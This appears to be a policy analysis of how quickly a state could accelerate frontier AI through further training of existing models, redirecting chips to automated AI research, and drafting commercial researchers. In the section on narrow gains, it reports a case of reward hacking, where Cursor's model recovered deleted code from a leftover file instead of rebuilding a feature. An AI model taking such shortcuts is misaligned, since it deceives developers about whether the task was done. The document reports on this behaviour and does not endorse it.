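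The newsletter Natural 20 quotes a Cursor executive as saying that roughly a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. These are the scores before and after:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
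| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor compiled from its own engineers' work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, the gain almost disappears if Moonshot's figure for Kimi is right. Composer 2 is clearly better at the work Cursor trained it for, but the public tests suggest a smaller improvement in coding overall.

In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it trained from the same Kimi weights. The Decoder reports that Cursor's own training took 85% of the compute this time, or 5.7 times Moonshot's share. The SWE-bench Multilingual score rose to 79.8. If Cursor calculated both percentages the same way, nearly doubling the further training added about six points to the score. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to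 Its Agent*.

Composer 2 also shows that reinforcement learning can use scattered data centers at a much larger scale than INTELLECT-2 did. Cursor's inference chips were in the United States and Europe, with no direct connection to the training cluster. After each update, Cursor sent those chips only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes. Even a slow link of 10 MB a second could carry those changes in several minutes.

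### DeepSeek's V3 models

DeepSeek's figures imply that V3's first run took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the continued pre-training for V3.2 took about 1.9 × 10²³ and the post-training at least 2.9 × 10²³. The continued pre-training and post-training total roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times MIRI's proposed limit on further training. A million H100-equivalents at 30% utilization could perform that many operations in under half an hour.

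DeepSeek took far longer, testing an experimental version in September 2025 and publishing the finished model in December. Developers spend much of such a period preparing tasks, trying out methods and testing the result, and more chips only partly speed this up. Reinforcement learning also proceeds in steps that each depend on the one before. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues took 7,400 steps. If each step took an illustrative ten minutes, the run would last 51 days however many chips the developer had. Cursor reduces the waiting by updating the model while its attempts at tasks are still under way.

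### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this by giving a model many tries at each problem. If the original model solves a problem once in 16 tries, a trained model that solves it every time has mainly become more reliable. If the original almost never solves it, training has probably added a new ability.

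*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that original models match or beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning when both get enough tries. Yuan and colleagues found that same year that models can learn to combine existing skills into new ones through reinforcement learning.

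Shen and colleagues ran an experiment with chess, where they could control everything a model had seen. They pre-trained small models on human games, showed them examples of reasoning, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves the models had almost never chosen, though it strengthened some wrong moves too. The larger models succeeded more often on a single try, but their chance of at least one success in 16 tries hardly changed.

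Cursor found that both measures improved for Composer 2. Its model had about a thousand times as many weights as the largest chess model, and its tasks were much longer, so either difference could explain the result. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability and sometimes extends what a model can do.

A breakout project may only need to make an existing model more reliable. Suppose a research task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. Raising the model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% would raise its chance of finishing the task from 12% to 82%. A rival that judged the danger from the original model's usual performance would badly underestimate what further training could achieve.

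### How returns change with more compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how the gains from reinforcement learning grow. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling and C is the compute used. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times, so the second tenfold increase adds much less than the first.

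When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, it correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000. But they measured success mainly on mathematics problems like those in the training set. More precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and larger models had higher ceilings. A state that reached the ceiling with one method might therefore get further with a better one.

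Cost also limits how long developers can keep scaling up reinforcement learning. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its o3 model as on o1. A developer can easily afford such an increase when reinforcement learning costs 4% as much as the original training run, but after two tenfold increases it would cost almost four times as much as that run.

A better starting model makes this spending more productive. In the chess experiments, models with more pre-training improved faster under reinforcement learning, and Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small mathematics model. For one chess model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. These models were tiny, so the percentages may not apply at the frontier.

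### Narrow gains and the need for a new base

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, and models learn to exploit weak ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted software feature but instead recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover file. Cursor had made 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2, and had to monitor the model for such shortcuts. A state that wanted better scientific judgment or strategy would have a harder time writing tasks, because a program cannot easily score the answers.

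This would be less of a problem for a project aimed at automating AI research, because much of that research is programming. The project would still need models that choose good experiments, and it may take weeks to find out whether an experiment was a good choice.

The developers in both cases eventually trained a new base model. After two rounds of further training on Kimi K2.5, Cursor worked with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. That training was under way when Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. Constantin (2026) reported on 8 July, in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, that a launch was imminent.

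According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the smaller of DeepSeek's two next-generation models beat V3.2's base on most of the company's tests, with about a third as many active weights. Its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operations rule, slightly less than V3's. The improvement came from better design and data, not all of which DeepSeek could have added to the old model.

Still, DeepSeek kept V3 competitive for about a year through further training, and even gave it a new way of handling long texts. A state in a hurry could probably go through several rounds of further training before it needed a new base model. It would need one sooner if its goal were far beyond the starting model's abilities.

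### Who holds the starting weights

The developer of a frontier model is in the best position to train it further. It has the weights of its unreleased models, the training software and the practice tasks.

A government that can compel the developer to cooperate could start from the same place. Copying the weights would take minutes, but the legal process could take much longer, particularly if the company resisted. The weights would be less useful without the software and tasks used to train them.

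Anyone with enough chips can start from public weights, including a state with no frontier company of its own. DeepSeek has published V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights, and estimates that the model's reasoning is three to six months behind the frontier. Companies also use such models across borders. Cursor uses Moonshot's Kimi as part of what Moonshot described as an authorized commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). Public models may fall further behind, though. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private.

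### The dispute over distillation

Distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities to people who never obtain its weights. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from these models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their AI development.

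China rejected the charge the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

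The quantities in the advisory are large enough to matter, since 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1. Its account of DeepSeek is less careful. The American models it lists as allegedly used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released after that period and could have contributed only to later versions of V3. The advisory's summary also claims "significantly shorter" development times but gives no figure.

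Anthropic, whose models are among the alleged targets, argues that Chinese companies stay close to the frontier because of distillation and gaps in export controls. Epoch AI concludes more modestly that distillation may reduce the compute needed severalfold but probably cannot make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. Distilled models also still need their own reinforcement learning to become good at long tasks.

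These savings mostly help a state that is behind. In an open breakout, its rivals could cut off access to their best models, though the state would keep any answers it had already collected.

### How long this route takes

The next table shows how long it would take to further train a model whose original run took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the estimated compute of the largest run of 2026. The times assume 30% utilization and enough parallel work for all the chips.

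| Compute relative to the original run | 350,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 days | 5 days | 1.4 days |
| 100% | 143 days | 50 days | 14 days |
| 300%, as for Composer 2 | 14 months | 150 days | 43 days |

One substantial round would most likely take two to three months, with a reasonable range of one to six. Finishing in one month would require a prepared developer with its tasks already written, a linked data center and a fairly small run. Six months would allow for a 150-day run on a million chips and a month of preparation and testing. If the project needed a new base model, pre-training it would add about three months, the time Epoch AI assumes for a new run, and bring the range to four to nine months.

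One round is more likely to be enough if the starting model is close to the danger threshold. An unreleased model six months ahead of the public ones could make a second round unnecessary, and rivals might not know it exists. The estimate would also fall if reinforcement learning began to work well on tasks that a program cannot score. It would rise if a government had to start from public weights or build its practice tasks from scratch.

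## Putting existing models to work on AI research

A state could also begin to break out without training a new model, by switching chips and the models running on them from serving customers to AI research. The switch might take only hours or days, because the same models would stay on the same chips and AI companies already use their models for this work. The speed of the research that followed is much harder to estimate. AI has probably already about doubled the pace of progress at one leading laboratory, but researchers disagree about whether the pace would keep rising on a fixed number of chips.

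### From chips to researchers

Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token. A model with 100 billion active weights therefore needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and an H100 working at 20% of its peak speed would produce about 1,000 tokens a second, spread over many conversations. The model size and the 20% are assumptions, since developers don't publish the size of their best models or how fast their chips run them.

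Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, picture each copy of a model producing about ten words a second, or 13 tokens. Suppose a state redirects a million H100-equivalents, half to run AI researchers and half to run their experiments:

500,000 chips × 1,000 tokens a second = 500 million tokens a second

500 million ÷ 13.3 tokens a second per copy = about 38 million copies

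A copy can work 168 hours a week instead of a human researcher's 40, which multiplies its output by 4.2, but it may need far more thinking to get the same result. Eth and Davidson warn that the first systems able to do the whole job might think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. The table converts copies into researcher-equivalents (the work of one full-time human researcher) for three fleets and three assumptions about how many seconds of a copy's thinking match one second of an expert's. The smallest and largest fleets are based on the low estimates of convertible compute at the end of 2025 for China and the United States, respectively.

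| Chips redirected | Copies | 100 seconds per expert second | 1,000 seconds | 10,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350,000 | 13 million | 550,000 | 55,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 million | 38 million | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| 3.5 million | 131 million | 5.5 million | 550,000 | 55,000 |

For comparison, Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide research AI software, most of whom do not work on the most capable models. Even on the least favorable assumption, the low estimate for China amounts to thousands of additional researchers.

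The conversion assumes that the models can do every part of the job. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, an unlimited number of copies could make research at most ten times faster. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed that if AI made coding about 100 times faster but left people to choose the experiments, research as a whole would go only about five times faster. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, considers a stricter case in which all the other work is a hard bottleneck. If that work used to take half a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double the output.

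How much a breakout would add to research also depends on how the chips were used before. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so moving every chip to research would only double its research computing. The increase would be larger under a regime that had banned automated research and moved the chips to serving customers.

### How better software could speed up its own improvement

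Eth and Davidson argue that once AI can do all of AI research, the research could accelerate without any new chips. They give the example of an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made its software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such AIs. Progress speeds up if the next doubling takes three papers, which the two AIs can write in a month and a half, but slows down if it takes six, which they need three months to write.

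The outcome therefore depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson measure this with a parameter, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. They count software as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking, whether because each copy is cheaper to run or because it is more capable. One doubling of software then requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so:

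Time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Each doubling is faster than the last if r is above 1, takes the same time if r is exactly 1, and is slower if r is below 1.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields, most of them made by Epoch AI. The last two columns show what the formula gives if the first doubling takes a month, which is Eth and Davidson's illustrative assumption. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement.

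| Field | r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% less time | 8 months |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% less time | 5 months |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 23% less time | 4 months |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | 39% less time | 2.5 months |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 41% less time | 2.5 months |

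The image recognition figure is the most relevant to current AI. It compares the fall in training compute between 2012 and 2022 with the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. Its margin of error is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data do not rule out a slowdown. The figure for algorithms in general is much less reliable. It divides a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

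Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate upwards, because these data leave out improvements made after pre-training and abilities that older models lacked. Their best guess for r is about 1 to 4. They expect r to fall eventually, since a fixed set of chips must have some physical limit, but they see no reason to think that limit lies just above human ability.

Even if r were below 1, this route would be unsafe for rivals. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year, before the slowdown became severe.

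### Whether AI researchers would end up waiting for chips

These estimates of r have a serious weakness. Computing power also grew every year in the period they cover, and the experiments it made possible may deserve much of the credit that the estimates give to researchers. In a breakout on existing chips, each improvement in software would increase the number of AI researchers, but the supply of chips for their experiments would stay fixed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in AI research. With that weighting, the return on labor alone falls about threefold, to below 1, and progress would slow down. The essay proposes measuring the effect of compute directly, for example by giving research teams randomly sized computing budgets.

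Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, the chip supply limits how fast research can go, however much labor is added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, that pattern gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labor and compute replace each other easily. But frontier models also grew, so experiments close to their size required more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead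 of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers add nothing without more experiments.

Neither figure is reliable, because both rest on 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI's accounts for OpenAI suggest otherwise, since the company spent more of its 2024 research budget on experiments than on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

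Epoch AI made the case for a bottleneck by borrowing a figure from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what this would mean, using a standard formula for output Y from compute K and labor L:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/elasticity, so ρ is about −0.4 when the elasticity is 0.7. The table shows how much faster software would improve with more labor and the same compute.

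| Increase in labor | ρ = −0.4 (manufacturing) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 (no ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100 times | 3.9× | 6× | 10× |
| 1,000 times | 4.9× | 10× | 32× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | no limit |

Forethought considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible, because it would mean that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make progress ten times faster than today. They could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, stop failed ones early, and work on methods that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that more efficient software does not increase their number. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over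 the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size.

This reply is a strong argument against the claim that progress needs a fixed number of huge experiments, but weaker support for the claim that small ones would be enough for an entire breakout. Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case the bottleneck would matter little at first and a great deal later. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could, within a year, produce a gain equal to 100,000 times more training compute.

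Most of this debate holds compute fixed, but redirecting a country's chips would provide both AI labor and compute for experiments. The low American estimate of 3.5 million convertible chips is about four times the 900,000 that OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025. If a state project divided its chips between AI researchers and experiments as a single company does, it would have four times as much compute for experiments. In Forethought's formula, 100 times the labor and four times the compute would speed up progress 12-fold with ρ at −0.4, compared with 3.9-fold from the labor alone. With ρ at 0, the speedup would be 20-fold instead of tenfold. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a huge project would duplicate no work. Still, the shortage of compute for experiments is a weaker objection to a breakout that pools a country's chips than to one inside a single company.

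### Speed-ups measured in 2026

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing, staff and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

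Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

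A twofold gain in overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
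2. Better algorithms require both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the gain, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labor needed today to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. That agreement offers limited reassurance, because METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

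The second step also assumes there is no ceiling. With the manufacturing figure, a threefold gain in algorithms would take about 22 times the labor, and Anthropic would already be more than halfway to the ceiling of 5.7, so the acceleration should level off soon. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against such a low ceiling. But Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks.

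METR's findings quickly changed forecasts. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

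The forecast is not independent confirmation, because Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single source of evidence. Their simpler methods extend recent trends and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several of these methods also use Anthropic's data. A mistake in Anthropic's data could therefore affect most of the November estimates.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. IFP, a Washington think tank, noted in August 2026 that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does find faster progress on three of four measures in data from 2023 onward, but links it to reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can speed up progress even if people do all the research. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration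 in late 2025.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended research

The strongest results come from tasks with a clear score. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%. IFP reports that Anthropic's models now clearly outperform people on a timed task of speeding up AI training code. An AI can try thousands of changes to such code and keep those that work, so it does not need good judgment about which to try first.

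Much of AI research gives no such quick answer. Researchers have to decide which experiments to run on scarce chips, interpret ambiguous results and guess whether a gain in a small model will carry over to a large one. This skill is often called research taste, and the evidence about it is thinner. In one project described by IFP, Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers, with five to seven days for each side. The result is impressive because nobody gave the models a method to follow, but the problem came with a measure of success, so they could check their own progress.

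METR's assessment points to the same limit. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Its twofold estimate also comes from benchmarks with well-specified tasks and may overstate progress on harder ones. IFP warns that gains on checkable problems may not carry over to messy work, and that even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress as ideas get harder to find.

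The difference affects timing because a breakout can use checkable research immediately. Faster code, more efficient inference and better practice tasks for reinforcement learning would all increase what the fleet could do. But if the larger decisions still needed human judgment, the project's best researchers would limit its speed, and most of the millions of copies would be helping them instead of working alone.

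### How much time this route would take

A state that doubled its rate of progress would need six months to make what was previously a year of progress. It would need about ten weeks at five times the old rate and about five weeks at ten times.

Forecasters expect larger speedups from full automation. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence at about a year, but their 80% range ran from about three months to more than 70 years.

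Very short times are less likely because developers usually have to train a model to benefit from a better algorithm. The AI Futures Project added the delay from training to its forecasting model in 2026, which lowered the forecast chance of a very fast takeoff. A substantial round of further training currently takes two to three months, though improvements to the tools around a model can take effect immediately.

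Today's models, working with people on a large redirected fleet of chips, would most likely need two to six months to make a year's worth of progress. Finishing in two months would require pooled chips, experienced researchers and a round of training at the fast end of current practice. It would take six months if the work went no faster than the twofold pace that METR measured. If AI could do all the research and r were well above 1, it could take only weeks. If experiments severely limited progress or the models' judgment remained poor, it could take more than six months.

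### Why rivals could miss it and training limits would not stop it

Putting existing models to work on AI research changes less that an outsider could observe than any other way of using a tolerated fleet. Pre-training may need new equipment and makes power use swing, but when a fleet switches from serving customers to doing research, the same models keep running on the same chips. An answer to a paying programmer and a step in an automated experiment can look almost identical in the hardware's activity, because they differ in who asked for the work and why.

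The results may also stay inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The sustained acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that public tests are also becoming less informative about the abilities most relevant to AI research.

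Even inspectors with good access may struggle to tell when a company has passed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it only "plausible" that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had passed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen private data that no rival government could expect to receive.

Limits on training runs do not affect this route until the project uses what it has learned to train a new model, and by then the research may have made the limits less effective. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed tenfold each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train could be reached under a 10²⁴ FLOP limit in three years. If automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast, it would take less than four months. Eth and Davidson therefore recommend that governments monitor companies'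 research progress and test the most powerful models they use internally, as well as track hardware.

Moving chips from research to serving customers, which IFP suggests as one way to pace automated research, does not solve the problem either. A government could move them back within days, because they would already be running capable models.

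## Moving commercial researchers into a state project

A breakout project needs people who know how to train frontier models, and almost all of these people work for private companies. A government could probably redirect a willing company within weeks, because its staff would keep working together with the same tools. Assembling a new team takes longer. Meta set up a new laboratory in 2025 and needed nine months to produce its first model, although it already had the chips. xAI started without a team or chips and needed 17 to 23 months.

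### How many people, and where they work

DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists about 200 contributors, about 150 of them in research and engineering. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists more than 500. Neither list covers everyone who built the data centers or the public software the teams relied on. A state project that started with a finished model and running data centers could probably manage with 200 to 1,000 technical staff.

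Public staff counts for AI companies are unreliable. AI Spectrum India's *AI sector generates over 200B as new study reveals most productive companies* lists 6,000 staff at Google DeepMind, 3,000 at OpenAI, 1,300 at Anthropic, 900 at xAI and 160 at DeepSeek. These figures are probably from 2025, and some of the revenue figures published with them look wrong. The companies have grown since then. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found that headcount at some frontier companies was at least doubling every year.

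Much of that growth is in jobs a breakout would not need. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles had risen to 31% of Anthropic's job openings and 28% of OpenAI's. It also points out that the companies' staff totals are not directly comparable, since many of OpenAI's employees do support work that Google may not count as AI work.

The four American-owned developers in the table had about 11,000 staff in total. If a third to a half of them developed models, that was roughly 4,000 to 6,000 people, and growth since then might have raised the number to between 5,000 and 10,000. Far fewer, perhaps several hundred, have been responsible for a major part of a frontier training run. Both figures are rough guesses because companies do not publish staff numbers by type of work.

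Most of these people work in a few cities. The American companies are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the US government has no power to compel anyone. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai are in Beijing.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a study of authors at leading AI conferences, in which 38% had taken their first degree in China, and reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. If the 38% and 72% figures describe the same group, about 27% of the conference authors were educated in China and work in the United States, and at most 11% were educated in China and work there. Conference authors are a much broader group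 than frontier developers, but an American project seems likely to depend heavily on people whom its security officers might want to exclude.

### Ways to get them

A government can obtain researchers in five main ways. The times in the table are judgments.

| Method | What happens | Time before work starts | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company works on the state's project with its own staff | Days to weeks | The company may reject the terms |
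| Takeover | The state gains control of the whole company | Weeks to months | Legislation, lawsuits and resignations |
| Secondment | Companies lend some of their staff | Weeks to months | Small numbers, split teams |
| Hiring away | The state or its contractor recruits individuals | Months | Pay and notice periods |
| Legal compulsion | The state orders a company or person to do the work | Days to issue an order, longer to enforce it | Courts and unwilling staff |

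Researchers are expensive to hire by the standards of public pay but cheap compared with chips. Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026) reports that the company's British arm employed an average of 110 people that year at a total cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards. At that rate, a thousand people would cost around $3 billion a year, less than 0.5% of what the biggest American technology companies planned to spend on computing clusters in 2026. The US federal government's general pay scale stops at around $200,000, so the government would have to recruit through a contractor.

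Notice periods could delay a project more than pay would. FutureSearch expects many senior employees who leave leading laboratories to spend six to 12 months on "garden leave", during which they may not start their next job. California law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so moves within the Bay Area can be much faster.

Secondment has been on a very small scale so far. In June 2025 the US Army made four current or former technology executives, two of them from OpenAI, part-time officers in its reserve. Their role was to advise the Army, not to train a model for it.

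### What the United States can compel

The main American law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the president can use it to put government orders at the front of a company's queue, which governments do regularly. The president can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate its materials, services and facilities, but governments have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s. Lawyers disagree about whether the act can force a company to make something it does not already sell. A frontier model built for the state would probably count as a new product, so the government would have its weakest legal case for the work a breakout most needed. Congress also has to keep renewing the act, and the extension in force in February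 2026 ran only until September.

A government seizing a laboratory outright would face a 1952 precedent, in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress. The ruling came eight weeks after he had seized them. The Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude leaves researchers free to resign. A military draft is an exception, but Congress let the power to draft people lapse in 1973.

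Two disputes with Anthropic in 2026 tested how much leverage the government has. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which discouraged others from using its products but did not compel its staff to do any work. Rozenshtein notes that other leading companies had reportedly accepted the terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work too. A government may therefore not need to compel one laboratory if another is willing.

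The second dispute went much faster. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Commerce lifted the order on 30 June.

The department did not publish its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department probably relied on its power to tell a company by private letter that an export needs a license. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict chip sales, but never so broadly. The Harvard Law Review calls export rules a "strained fit" for access to a model.

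The two cases suggest that the US government can stop a laboratory's work within hours but cannot quickly make an unwilling laboratory do new work. Stopping a product requires only that executives obey, while research also requires hundreds of people to cooperate. The June order locked some of those people out of the models they were working on.

### What China can compel

Chinese law gives the state more power over individuals. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Once the state has declared a mobilization, the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets it requisition civilian resources and assign defense duties to most working-age adults. Neither law is publicly known to have been used to staff an AI project.

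Beijing has instead tightened its control over travel. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Some have had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

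Formal rules followed on 15 September, allowing exit bans on citizens who break technology export rules and bans of six months to three years on people who return after illegal activities abroad. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says the rules give the authorities a "wide remit" that outsiders will understand only once there are cases. Later that month the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, summarized another Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The limits are not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether they cover every restricted person's family.

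The stated purpose of these measures is to stop technology from leaking abroad. They also keep researchers within the state's reach, which would help in a breakout, but they are not evidence that Beijing has moved anyone into a state project.
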